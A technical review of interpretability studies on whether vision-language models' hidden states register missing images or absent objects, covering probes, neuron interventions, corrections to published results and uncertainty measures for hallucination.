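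### Black, or unable to answer?

Hong and Quan also recalculated LAD for three models using one of the six sentences at a time, which bears more closely on whether the models represent a lack of evidence. With only "The image is completely black", Qwen3-VL-8B's LAD was above the cut-off in every pair. With only "I cannot determine the answer from this image", its LAD was below the cut-off in 81.3% of pairs, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's was below it in 96.3%. Other sentences about being unable to see any content gave similar results for both models.

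The black rectangle thus makes these models much more likely to describe the picture as black, but hardly more likely to respond that they cannot answer. A person would infer from the picture being black that they cannot answer. LAD doesn't show that the models make this inference, because it would also be high if they only encoded the colour of the picture, as they would encode the colour of a car.

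### The correction

These shares come from a corrected version of the paper. Earlier versions put visual sycophancy at 75.9% across the nine models and robust refusal at zero. In those versions, Hong and Quan counted a model's reply as sycophantic if it scored higher than the most probable prepared sentence, assuming that any reply to a black picture must be an invention. But many replies were refusals in the model's own words, and these were counted as sycophantic too, because a model's own reply nearly always scores higher than a sentence somebody else wrote.

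Of the 6,828 pairs above both cut-offs, the old rule classified all but one as visual sycophancy, including 4,299 refusals. It gave Qwen3-VL-32B a visual sycophancy rate of 98.9%, although that model invented an answer in only 1.1% of cases. The corrected version uses the judge's verdict instead, which lowers visual sycophancy to 28.1% and raises robust refusal to 47.8%.

Hong and Quan have withdrawn their claims that visual sycophancy dominates and that refusal has disappeared. In the corrected results, models that are more accurate with the original photographs show less visual sycophancy, with a rank correlation of −0.65, where earlier versions reported +0.60. The data and the probe results are unchanged, but Hong and Quan now conclude from the probes only that the models register the blank image. They no longer claim that the models preserve the evidence needed for the answer and then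 ignore it.

### What a reader could notice

Hong and Quan checked the scores against visible behaviour by asking two people from outside the field to examine 150 pairs. The annotators saw both pictures, the question and the two replies, but no scores or class names. Replies in which the annotators found some acknowledgement of the problem tended to have higher LAD scores than the others (AUROC 88.5%). VNS separated changed or missing answers from unchanged ones less accurately (AUROC 74.9%).

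Of the 25 visual sycophancy cases that the annotators coded the same way, 20 (80%) were direct answers with no sign that the picture was black. The share was 44% in earlier versions because the class then included explicit refusals. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from about 60% to 90%. A high share is also expected, since the class now contains only replies that the judge had already marked as inventions. The new finding is that a reader could not have identified these cases from the text, even though the black picture had made an admission considerably more likely.

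When a model does have the photograph, neither score predicts well whether it will answer correctly, with AUROCs of 55% for LAD and 56% for VNS. Accuracy still rose by 4.7 percentage points on average when Hong and Quan kept only the half of each model's answers that looked best on these scores. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 9.5 points, while Pixtral-12B lost 0.7.

### Larger models and newer models

Visual sycophancy increased with size in both model families that Hong and Quan examined. It rose from 25.5% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to 40.1% in the 72-billion-parameter version, and from 34.3% to 48.0% between the 11- and 90-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. The rate of invented answers rose from 45.8% to 76.4% in Llama but fell slightly in Qwen2.5-VL, from 45.8% to 40.4%, so Hong and Quan's conclusion that larger models of the same generation fabricate more often is true only of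 Llama. Visual sycophancy still rose in Qwen2.5-VL because the larger model's predictions depended more on the picture. As a result, more of its invented answers passed the VNS cut-off, and far fewer pairs were in the language shortcut class.

The newer Qwen3-VL models are the exception. They acknowledged the black rectangle in more than 90% of pairs, although they were only a few points more accurate with the original photographs than the Qwen2.5-VL models. Hong and Quan suspect that the later stages of training caused the difference, but they cannot separate this from other changes between generations. Their two attempts to train the behaviour out of Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed.

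The exception may also be limited to blank pictures. With an unrelated photograph, Qwen3-VL-32B still asserted objects from the question in 14.3% of cases, more than the 9.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. When Lan and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-32B no picture, it never chose "unknown". Their test required it to choose from fixed answers, while Hong and Quan's models could add a remark about the picture, so the answer format may explain part of the difference.

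### Why a black picture is easy to detect

The probe results are less impressive because they are easy to achieve. A black rectangle and a photograph are different inputs, so a network will normally have different hidden states for them. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, discusses this problem for text models, where researchers use probes to find out whether a model saw a test during training. A probe trained to separate two sets of examples will use any difference that separates them. Braun therefore requires two controls: the same probe trained on random labels, and the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the sets.

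Hong and Quan ran the first of these controls on three models. They randomly split the hidden states for ordinary photographs into two groups, and the probe did no better than guessing, with accuracy no higher than 53% at any layer. This shows that the probe cannot separate arbitrary groups. They conclude that it responds specifically to the presence or absence of visual content, but the control doesn't establish this, because a probe that separated kitchens from beaches would also pass.

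The probe could hardly outperform a surface classifier. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) detected black images with near-perfect recall using simple pixel statistics, such as how much the brightness varies. Hong and Quan's noise images don't solve this problem, because random noise also looks nothing like a photograph.

A more informative experiment would train the probe on black pictures and test it on noise, or on runs with no image. If the probe still worked, it would have found something common to different kinds of missing evidence. The models' behaviour gives some reason to doubt that they treat these cases alike. Qwen2.5-VL-7B invented answers more often for noise (67.9%) than for black pictures (45.8%), while Qwen2.5-VL-72B showed the opposite pattern (9.4% for noise and 40.4% for black pictures).

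*Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) measures how much hidden states change when a blank picture replaces the original. Seven models answered questions about photographs, and the same answers were then run through the models with a blank picture. The distance between the two sets of hidden states, measured at the last token, generally grew towards the later layers. It was larger for confident answers than for uncertain ones, and larger for correct answers than for wrong ones.

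The researchers infer that confident and correct answers rely more on the picture. That is plausible, but confidence itself may increase the distance, because the later hidden states are close to the output and a picture that makes one word nearly certain will move them a long way. In either case, the distance measures how much the picture contributed, and a small contribution does not amount to a state that marks the evidence as missing.

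Even if a hidden state registered that the image was missing, it might not affect the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from vision networks that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the object tokens, but activation patching showed that these tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens changed the prediction even though probes recovered little about the count.

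### A real picture that does not fit the question

An unrelated photograph is a better test than a black one because it looks normal, so a detector has to relate the picture to the question. It is also harder for models to handle. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that training models to decline to answer eliminated mirages on blank images. The remaining mirages were mostly answers about a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's scan.

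Miah and colleagues paired questions from ten benchmarks with their own image, another image from the same benchmark, an image from a different benchmark, or a black image. Leaving out the black images, they trained a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to recognise whether the image belonged to the question. The probe used the hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model began to answer, and reached an AUROC of 90.3%. At layer 7, which they did not select for its performance, the AUROC was 81.3% overall, with 87.3% for images from a different benchmark and 75.3% for images from the same one.

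The study also includes something close to Braun's second control. Miah and colleagues built a detector from CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a text and an image match. Without access to Qwen's hidden states, this detector reached 82.5% on the same pairs. The best probe scored about 8 points higher than the detector, and the layer 7 probe scored slightly lower. Qwen's hidden states therefore carry information about the mismatch before the answer starts, but most of that information is also available from a simple comparison of the text and image. The remaining 8 points could come from a state that marks the mismatch, or from Qwen's better understanding of the questions.

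### The same picture with two wordings

A model may also have the right picture and answer without using it, as Asadi and colleagues suspected. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this in the hidden states of Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. To label the examples, they ran each question with and without the image and compared the two replies:

- If both gave the same answer in similar words (a similarity above 0.7 on a scale based on word counts), they labelled the reply with the image "mirage-like".
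- If the reply without the image said that the image was missing or that the question was unanswerable without it, they labelled the reply with the image "non-mirage-like".
- If the model described an image in both cases but the replies differed, they treated the example as ambiguous and left it out.

If the two labels came from different questions, a probe could easily separate them by topic, for example. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times without changing its meaning. When one wording led to a mirage-like reply and another to a non-mirage-like reply about the same image, they used the two as a contrastive pair, with at most one pair per question. This left 164 training examples for Ovis and 738 for Qwen, from two medical benchmarks (VQA-RAD and MedXpertQA) and the general benchmark MMMU-Pro. The researchers excluded a third model and a fourth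 benchmark because they yielded too few non-mirage-like replies.

The probes used hidden states from the run with the image. A "difference" probe also subtracted the hidden states from the run without the image. The table gives accuracies for the residual stream after training on contrastive pairs. Guessing would score 50%. The last row is for a simple classifier that used only the words of the replies.

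| Probe | Ovis, VQA-RAD | Ovis, all three | Qwen, VQA-RAD | Qwen, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one layer | 75.0% | 72.2% | 72.0% | 61.2% |
| Two-layer network, one layer | 72.2% | 72.8% | 72.4% | 60.4% |
| Linear, all layers together | 67.0% | 64.0% | 67.4% | 57.0% |
| Linear, difference between runs | 97.4% | 91.8% | 96.0% | 77.4% |
| Words only | 61.9% | 64.9% | 59.1% | 52.2% |

The difference probe has by far the best results and the easiest task. The researchers averaged hidden states over the tokens of the reply, and the reply produced without the image often explicitly states that the image is missing. That statement determined the example's label, so the probe can succeed by detecting the refusal in the refusal's own hidden states. The labelling rule would score 100% by definition if applied to the same two replies.

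The ordinary linear probe is the fairer test. Across all three benchmarks, it beats the words-only classifier by 7 points for Ovis and 9 for Qwen. Ben-Levi and colleagues take this to show that the probes detect more than surface wording. The margin is modest, though, and a stronger text classifier might close it. The words-only classifier also did better in one comparison, on the outputs of Ovis's feed-forward layers for MedXpertQA, where there were only 18 training examples. Probes on attention heads scored up to 81%, but that figure is inflated because it is the highest of many scores, across all heads and layers, on a small test set.

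Averaging hidden states over the reply also limits the ordinary probe. The reply contains the model's answer, so the probe may be responding to the answer's content or how confidently it is worded. Braun warns about this problem in text models and reads hidden states only before the answer, as Miah and colleagues did.

The labels are a further weakness, as Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers compare a model's replies with and without the X-ray, and use this as a stand-in for whether the model relied on the image. But a model may give the same answer both times because it ignored the X-ray, or because it used the X-ray and reached the answer it would have guessed anyway. The second possibility is common with yes/no questions, of which VQA-RAD has many. A model that refuses to answer without the image may also still make poor use of it when it is there.

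### One kind of mirage or two

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two causes. With "textual biases", the model answers from the text without using its visual representations. With "spurious images", it constructs false visual content internally and answers as if it had seen it. Removing clues from the questions would help only with mirages caused by textual biases.

Their main evidence is that the probes generally work best on VQA-RAD, whose short questions offer few clues. GPT-5-mini judged that a person would need the image for 98% of the VQA-RAD questions that produced mirages, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. The researchers also measured how much the question's text helps the model, with what they call the Prior Harnessing Index:

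PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable. The average was 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the negative value means that the question made the correct answer less probable. The researchers infer that mirages on VQA-RAD rely mostly on spurious images, while the other two benchmarks mix both kinds of mirage, which would make a single probe less accurate.

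A more direct test did not support this account. If the mixture were the problem, probes should improve when trained separately on questions that need the image and questions that don't. On MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, the separate probes scored only 58–61%, no better than before. Ben-Levi and colleagues respond that people and models may need the image for different questions, and they describe the two mechanisms as a hypothesis. VQA-RAD also differs from the other benchmarks in ways that could themselves affect the probes, such as having yes/no questions and no multiple-choice options.

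None of these results shows a false image inside the model. The researchers found no trace of mirages in the vision encoder, but the contrastive pairs could not have revealed one there, because the encoder receives the same picture for both prompts in a pair and never receives the question. To look for a false image, one could train a probe to recognise pneumonia in the hidden states for real X-rays, then apply it to runs in which the model reports pneumonia without an X-ray. The probe would have to distinguish pneumonia in an image from pneumonia the model is about to mention, since the word alone could produce a similar state.

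## Whether hidden states register that a particular object is absent or was missed

A kitchen photograph without a refrigerator looks ordinary and gives the model ordinary image tokens. The model can't detect the absence from the input's format, as it might detect a failed upload, or from the picture's overall appearance, as it might detect a black rectangle. If its hidden states register the absence, they must carry information about the refrigerator specifically.

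### Reading objects from image tokens

In 2024, Jiang and colleagues tested whether hidden states in the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP distinguish objects that are in a photograph from objects that are not. They used internal confidence, their logit-lens measure of how strongly the image tokens suggest an object. They had both models caption 5,000 photographs and calculated the measure for all 80 MSCOCO object types. Each photograph lacked most of these objects. Objects in the photograph generally scored higher than absent ones. In LLaVA, the highest values also tended to fall on the patches that showed the object.

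Real and hallucinated objects are harder to separate within a model's own captions, because the model has mentioned both. Internal confidence separated them with an AUROC of 83% for InstructBLIP and 68% for LLaVA. The probability each model assigned to the object's word when generating it did about as well as chance, at 55% and 47%. The image tokens therefore held information about which mentions were wrong that the word probabilities hardly reflected. Internal confidence had a smaller advantage in two other models, with 75% against 66% for LLaVA-NeXT and 83% against 73% for Cambrian-1.

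Low internal confidence still doesn't show that the model has registered an object as absent. Jiang and colleagues found that the method's accuracy on individual patches varied widely between object types. They suspect that accuracy is low for "person" because the logit lens gives higher probabilities to more specific words, such as "skier" or "girl". If so, "person" can score low even when a person is in plain view and well represented. The formula also takes a maximum, so the score reflects only the strongest sign of presence anywhere in the picture, and not any evidence against an object. If an image token did encode "no refrigerator", the logit lens might even give the word "refrigerator" a high probability there and raise the score.

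### Erasing an object

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether these traces affect captions. Their editing method, ProjectAway, passes the object's name through the language model and takes the hidden state of its last token, t, as the object's direction. It then compares every image token's hidden state k with that direction. Where the two point the same way (k · t > 0), it replaces k with

k′ = k − α · (k · t ÷ ‖t‖²) · t

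Setting α = 1 removes exactly the part of k that lies along t. The researchers chose the values with the greatest effect, 1.5 for InstructBLIP and 3.5 for LLaVA, which subtract more than this part. At α = 3.5, a component of 2 along the refrigerator direction becomes −5, so the edited image tokens point away from "refrigerator".

The edit removed hallucinated objects from the captions in 83% of cases for InstructBLIP and 86% for LLaVA, compared with 16% and 7% for objects that were really in the image. Jiang and colleagues infer that hallucinated objects are represented more weakly in the image tokens and are therefore easier to erase.

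The fact that erasing the chair direction helped fits better with image tokens that carried a faint sign of a chair than with tokens that marked it as absent. If the tokens had marked the chair as absent and the language prior had supplied the word anyway, the erasure should not have helped. The erasure overshot, though, which weakens this argument because tokens that point away from "chair" might suppress the word wherever it came from.

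Erasing all the hallucinated objects in a picture at once removed 73% of them from LLaVA's captions, but the total number of hallucinated objects fell by only 23%, from 4,372 to 3,348. The rewritten captions must therefore contain roughly 2,000 new ones. The edit suppresses the objects it targets without making the model less likely to mention weakly supported objects in general. The researchers used human annotations to choose which objects to erase. When they used low internal confidence instead, the number of hallucinated objects in 500 other photographs fell by about a quarter in both models.

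### What the model attends to

Internal confidence is measured across the whole picture, so one bowl-like patch anywhere can give a hallucinated bowl a high score. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, looked only at the parts of the picture that LLaVA-1.5-7B attends to as it writes the object's name. In layers 20 to 27, where attention to the picture was strongest, the model attended to it about as much when naming hallucinated objects as when naming real ones.

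The model attended to different image content for real and hallucinated objects. For a real suitcase, the logit lens decoded the attended image tokens as fragments such as "suit" or "lug". For a hallucinated cell phone, the model attended to a blurry patch on the ground, which did not decode to anything like a phone. Wang and colleagues turned this into a test that compares the object word with the three most attended image tokens. The test's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged objects that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinations it flags, was 0.79, compared with 0.68 for internal confidence.

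They then masked the attended regions and had the model describe the picture again. About two thirds of the hallucinated objects disappeared, which the researchers attribute to the model having misread ambiguous regions. The model still named the other third, but its attention moved to other regions, which the logit lens often decoded correctly. The researchers attribute these cases to expectations from context, such as expecting a microwave in a kitchen. A new description can omit an object for unrelated reasons, so a control that masks random regions of the same size would make the two-to-one split easier to interpret.

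In the cases driven by context, the hidden states may correctly represent a toaster while the model writes "microwave". An outside observer can detect the mismatch by comparing the two, even if no single state in the model encodes "there is no microwave".

The image tokens themselves may sometimes be wrong. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a photograph of a skateboarder in which LLaVA reported two benches, though there were none. A linear probe gave "bench" a high probability at some image positions, which the model processes before it writes anything. In Harding's terms, this would be a misrepresentation. But the example is a single conversation, and the probe was trained to predict which objects LLaVA mentioned, whether or not they were in the photographs. It could be responding to skate-park scenery that tends to make LLaVA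 mention benches.

### Neurons that respond to unsupported words

A hidden state can represent "asked for and not found" only after the model has received the question. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, therefore examined the words of the question, mainly in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They assembled 600 pairs of photographs that differ in one element, such as a dog lying on a meadow and a dog lying on a bed. For each photograph, they asked one yes/no question that matched it and one that matched the other photograph in the pair. The correct answer to the second question is "no" because one of its words refers to something that isn't in the picture.

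The model answered 95.2% of the questions that fit the image correctly, but only 48.0% of those that didn't. On open questions, such as "What is the dog lying on?", it was right 88.6% of the time. It could therefore often tell a meadow from a bed but still agreed with a question that named the wrong one.

To find out whether anything inside the model registered the unsupported word, Kim and colleagues looked at its feed-forward networks. Each layer has one, and it processes every token separately through thousands of units called neurons. For each neuron, they collected its activations at words that the picture supported and at words that it did not. They divided the range of activations into bins and scored how little the two distributions overlapped:

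S = 1 − Σₖ √(P(k) · A(k))

P(k) is the share of activations for present words that fall in bin k, and A(k) is the share for absent words. The score is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose a neuron's activation is low for 90% of present words and high for 10%, but low for 40% of absent words and high for 60%. The score is then 1 − (√0.36 + √0.06) ≈ 0.16, so even a fairly clear difference produces a modest score.

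The highest-scoring neurons, which Kim and colleagues call visual absence-aware neurons, were most common in the middle layers. The researchers suggest that the early layers process the picture and the text, and the middle layers then check whether the two match.

They also tested whether the neurons respond to absence in general or to particular words. Activations were more alike for two different words whose objects were missing from the picture than for the same word with and without its object in the picture. A neuron that only detected the word "woman" would show the opposite pattern. This is the most direct evidence so far for a signal of absence that is common to several objects.

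However, the researchers selected the neurons using only questions that the model answered correctly, so every absent word went with the answer "no" and every present word with "yes". The neurons might therefore reflect an early leaning towards one answer. Measuring them at the word, before the question ends, makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Zeroing and doubling the neurons

Kim and colleagues then altered the 100 highest-scoring neurons in each of layers 8 to 16, a total of 900, or about 0.26% of the model's neurons. At the meaningful words of each question, they set these neurons' activations either to zero or to twice their normal value. They repeated both changes with 900 randomly chosen neurons.

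| Change | Accuracy, answer "yes" | Accuracy, answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 48.0% |
| Zero random neurons | 95.2% | 48.5% |
| Zero absence-aware neurons | 96.0% | 41.5% |
| Double random neurons | 95.2% | 47.7% |
| Double absence-aware neurons | 95.2% | 50.5% |

These neurons affect the answers, since changing random ones made almost no difference. But the effect is small: out of every 600 questions with an unsupported word, zeroing the neurons reduces the number of correct answers by 39, and doubling them increases it by 15. The model still rejects most of the questions it rejected before when the neurons are zeroed, so other parts of the network must carry much of what it needs to say "no". It still wrongly agrees with almost half of these questions when the neurons are doubled.

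The results also don't show that the neurons carry information specifically about absence. Zeroing them lowered accuracy on the "no" questions and slightly raised it on the others, which would also happen if zeroing made the model more likely to answer "yes" in general. Zeroing the same neurons on questions with a different answer format, such as a choice between "meadow" and "bed", could test this.

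### An override and its cost

A classifier can extract much more information from such neurons than the model's answers show. Kim and colleagues used their own question set to train a linear classifier for each of several models. They then replaced the model's answer with "no" if the classifier flagged any word in the question as absent, and with "yes" otherwise. The table shows percent accuracy before and after this override.

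| Model | Test | Answer "yes" | Answer "no" | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Kim and colleagues' own | 95.2 → 89.5 | 48.0 → 77.5 | 71.6 → 83.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE, random | 90.7 → 78.7 | 88.6 → 97.5 | 89.7 → 88.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE, adversarial | 90.7 → 78.2 | 68.8 → 91.5 | 79.8 → 84.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Kim and colleagues' own | 87.3 → 87.6 | 72.7 → 86.7 | 80.0 → 87.1 |
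| Qwen2-VL-7B | POPE, adversarial | 84.6 → 76.5 | 89.1 → 94.5 | 86.8 → 85.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | POPE, adversarial | 85.1 → 78.0 | 79.3 → 89.9 | 82.2 → 84.0 |

On the researchers' own test, the classifier was right on about 77.5% of the questions whose correct answer was "no", and LLaVA was right on about 48.0%. So on at least 29.5% of these questions, the classifier detected the unsupported word from the neurons even though the model answered "yes". These cases matter most for hallucination, and they make it less likely that the neurons only encode the answer the model is about to give.

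The classifier's success on POPE, which it was not trained on, suggests that the signal extends to other objects. But the classifier improved accuracy on absent objects while reducing it on present ones. LLaVA's accuracy on POPE's "yes" questions fell by 12 points or more, and Qwen2-VL-7B became less accurate overall on all three versions of the test. When mPLUG-Owl2, another open model, answered questions about writing in pictures, its accuracy on "yes" questions fell much further, from 85.7% to 31.0%.

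Some of the overall gain might also be possible without reading any neurons. LLaVA answers "yes" too often, so requiring a higher probability of "yes" relative to "no" before counting an answer as "yes" would correct part of the bias. Answers adjusted this way would be a fairer baseline than LLaVA's unadjusted answers.

The signal was less useful for captions, where the model introduces the words itself. Kim and colleagues had the classifier check each new word and replace it if it seemed unsupported. LLaVA-1.5's two CHAIR scores fell only from 60.0 to 58.6 and from 29.0 to 28.1.

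### Predicting an error before the first word

Other researchers have tried to predict whether the whole answer will be wrong. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 10,000 questions from six benchmarks. GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference answer and labelled it as hallucinated or not. On 200 examples, its labels matched the consensus of three people 97% of the time.

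The researchers then trained small neural networks to predict these labels from the model's state before it wrote anything. They tried the average output of the vision encoder, the hidden state at the last image token, and the hidden state at the last question token. Averaged over the eight models, the AUROCs for the final layer were 69%, 69% and 87%. Gemma-3-12B had the highest figure for the question token, 93%, up from 72% in the first layer, while FastVLM-7B had only 61%.

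The advantage of the question token is unsurprising, because the image tokens carry no information about what the question asks. At most, they can show that the picture is of a kind on which the model often makes mistakes. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) found, for example, that models make more counting errors on crowded pictures, which also produce different activations in the vision encoder. A probe can therefore appear to predict errors when it only detects crowding.

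A probe on the question token could take a similar shortcut. Some kinds of question are harder than others, so recognising the kind would give the probe some success. The models hallucinated on 47% of questions about time and video but only 7% of those about attributes. Within broader categories, the average AUROC was 71% for relationships, 80% for attributes, 83% for miscellaneous questions and 88% for objects. The AUROCs for objects and attributes may be swapped, because the paper's text classes 34.9% of the questions as being about objects and 16.2% as being about attributes, while its results table has these shares the other way round.

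More importantly, HALP's labels record whether the model's answer is wrong, not whether an object is absent. A good HALP probe should give a low score when a model correctly says that a kitchen has no refrigerator, and a high score when the model says this about a kitchen whose refrigerator it missed. A probe that only detected absent objects would do badly at this task, and a probe can do well without the model having a state that marks absence. Kogilathota and colleagues have good evidence that the risk of a wrong answer can be partly decoded before the model answers, which is useful for deciding when to withhold an answer.

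### Objects behind a black patch

Researchers can isolate the effect of one object by removing it and leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a black patch to cover one object in each of 500 photographs from the MSCOCO training set, which developers often use to train VLMs. In 49.0% of cases, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly denied that the covered object was visible. Qwen2-VL-2B did so in 94.2% of cases, but the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B did so in only 64.2%.

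The researchers then trained linear probes to tell whether a photograph contained a given type of object. They trained the probes on unaltered photographs and tested them on the covered ones. This avoids the common problem of a probe learning to use the black patch as a sign of absence.

Probes on image features were 100% accurate at first and 94.92% accurate deep in the language model, while the model answered correctly 80.79% of the time. The gap of about 14 points suggests that the hidden states contained more information about the objects than the answers reflected. The 80.79% figure matches none of the eleven models' scores in the main test, so the probing experiment evidently used a different selection of questions.

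Some of the probes' success may still come from the loss of visual evidence, without the model having marked the object as missing. The right answer for a covered object is always "no", and a black patch resembles no object, so it could lower the score of any probe that detects signs of presence. Showing how much this matters would require separate accuracy figures for objects that remained visible in the same pictures.

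Li and colleagues conclude that the model fails at the last step, where the unembedding matrix turns a hidden state into word scores. Their comparison doesn't isolate that step, because the probes average the hidden states of many tokens while the unembedding matrix receives only the final token's. If information about the refrigerator was present at the image positions but never reached the final token, the probes would succeed and the model would fail, even if the last step worked perfectly. Probing only the final token at the last layer would be a better test.

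### Objects that the model missed

The informative misses are those in which the evidence reached the language model and the answer was still wrong. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined 100 of LLaVA-1.5's errors on adversarial POPE questions. In about 15, the model concentrated its attention on the relevant object. For example, it might attend only to a chair and still answer that there was no chair.

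The paper's explanation is that attention retrieved the right information and the later layers mistranslated it. But attention shows only where the model gathers information from, and Wang and colleagues found that a model can attend just as strongly to a patch it misreads. Decoding the attended tokens in these 15 cases would show whether the model had recognised the chair before denying it was there, or had attended to the right place without recognising the chair.

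Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, studied a related failure, in which the model sees an insect or a building but can't tell which one it is. They asked Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B 6,979 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. They had discarded every question that any of the models could answer when given a blank white picture.

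The researchers counted a model as recognising the subject of a picture only if it could tell the right name from three wrong ones. For a picture of a pale tussock moth, for example, the model had to say "yes" when asked whether it showed that moth and "no" when asked about each of three other insects. A linear probe then predicted the outcome from the hidden state at the last image token, using four of the later layers. The researchers measured the probe's performance by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Unlike AUROC, its chance level depends on how common the outcome is.

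The probe scored 86.7, compared with 74.5 for guessing. The best probe on the end of the prompt scored 80.1, and measures of uncertainty in the finished answer scored 77.7 or less. So before the model reads the question, its image tokens carry some information about whether it will recognise the subject. That information may be a sign that recognition has failed, but it may also reflect how famous or distinctive the subject is, since a probe could learn that models usually recognise famous landmarks and often fail on obscure moths.

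Another experiment by Vo and colleagues produced a more striking but less informative result. They took pictures that a model recognised and degraded them step by step with blur, noise, compression and lower resolution until the model no longer recognised them. They then trained a probe to distinguish these pictures from clear ones whose subject the model had never recognised. The probe scored 97.0, compared with 31.4 for guessing.

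As with the black rectangles, the probe could succeed just by detecting that the picture was degraded. A harder comparison would use equally blurred pictures, only some of which the model still recognises. If the probe could tell those apart, it would be detecting the loss of recognition and not just the blur.

The probes also transferred unevenly. When trained only on celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings and then tested on plants and animals, the degradation probe scored 84.9 and the recognition probe scored 74.7. The recognition score is about chance level in the main test, though chance may differ for plants and animals. Vo and colleagues caution that their labels describe how a model behaves in these tests and don't establish the cause of an error. Their degraded pictures also leave out common reasons for missing an object, such as another object blocking it.

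### One signal or many

A model could keep only separate evidence for each kind of object, or it could also compute a shared state meaning that the object just mentioned matches nothing in the picture. Separate evidence is enough to explain most of these results. For internal confidence and the attention test, someone outside the model has to name the object and make the comparison. Li and colleagues' probes each test for one type of object. The HALP and recognition probes work across many objects, but they predict errors and recognisability, respectively, rather than absence.

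*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) studied how models judge hazards on construction sites. In Qwen2.5-VL, probes detected whether a worker was present with an AUROC above 95% from about the eighth layer of the vision encoder, and 100% at the component that joins the encoder to the language model. For excavators, the AUROC reached 99.9%.

The same study used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Single features tracked workers (86%) and excavators (83%) fairly well, but the best single feature for whether the worker was near the excavator reached only 55%. A probe on the whole hidden state reached 82%. A match between a word and a picture is also a relation, so a general absence signal might be spread over many neurons in the same way. That could be one reason zeroing 900 of them had so little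 effect on LLaVA's answers.

The neurons that Kim and colleagues found remain the best candidate for a general signal of absence. They respond similarly to different words for things absent from the image, and a classifier trained on them works on a benchmark that it wasn't trained on. Every question mentions the object, so the mention alone can't explain why the neurons respond differently when the object is absent than when it is present.

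The neurons' response may not distinguish an absent object from a missed one, however. The researchers created their own pairs of photographs because the differences in an existing collection were often too hard to see, so they tested the neurons only on obvious absences. A further test could use a kitchen where the refrigerator is hidden behind a matching panel. If the neurons responded to "refrigerator" there as they do in a kitchen without one, they would be registering that the model had found no match. They would then represent that the model had not seen a refrigerator, rather than that there was none.

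## Whether hallucinated objects come with measurable uncertainty

Even without a state that marks an object as absent, a model might be less certain when it names an object that isn't there. This would be a convenient warning sign, because researchers can measure some kinds of uncertainty from the output probabilities alone. But uncertainty about which word to use can differ from uncertainty about what is in the picture. A model may split probability between "fridge" and "refrigerator" when the refrigerator is in plain view, or give "refrigerator" a high probability when the picture doesn't show one, because most kitchens have one.

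### Four measures of uncertainty

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how unlikely a word was when the model wrote it:

NLL = −log p(word | image, prompt, earlier words)

With natural logarithms, a word with a probability of 60% has an NLL of 0.51, and a word with a probability of 5% has an NLL of 3.0.

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all the words w that it could write next:

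H = −Σ_w p(w) · log p(w)

The entropy is 0.69 if two words are equally likely, and 0.33 if one has a probability of 90% and the other 10%. *VAUQ* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole answer by averaging the entropy over its tokens.

NLL and entropy both include uncertainty about wording. Semantic entropy is an attempt to remove it by measuring disagreement across samples. The researcher has the model answer the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates

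SE = −Σ_c p(c) · log p(c)

In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of answers that fall in group c. If eight of ten answers mention a refrigerator and two don't, SE is 0.50. If all ten mention it, SE is zero, however much their wording varies.

Researchers can also ask the model to check its own caption. Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, take each object that a model has mentioned and ask, for example, "Is there a refrigerator in this image?" They then compare the scores ℓ that the model gives to "yes" and "no" before softmax turns them into probabilities:

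P(yes) = Σ_yes e^ℓ ÷ (Σ_yes e^ℓ + Σ_no e^ℓ)

Each sum includes both capitalised and lower-case spellings. A P(yes) near 50% indicates uncertainty. A P(yes) near zero is a confident denial of an object that the model has just described, so this measure also detects contradictions between the caption and the later answer.

### Confident and wrong

Entropy may be low because the picture settles the question or because the text does. To separate these cases, Park and colleagues used ViLP, a dataset that pairs each question with one picture that fits common knowledge and another that contradicts it. For example, a pair might ask what colour the bananas are, with yellow bananas in one picture and blue ones in the other. The researchers tested how well entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones, as judged by GPT-5.

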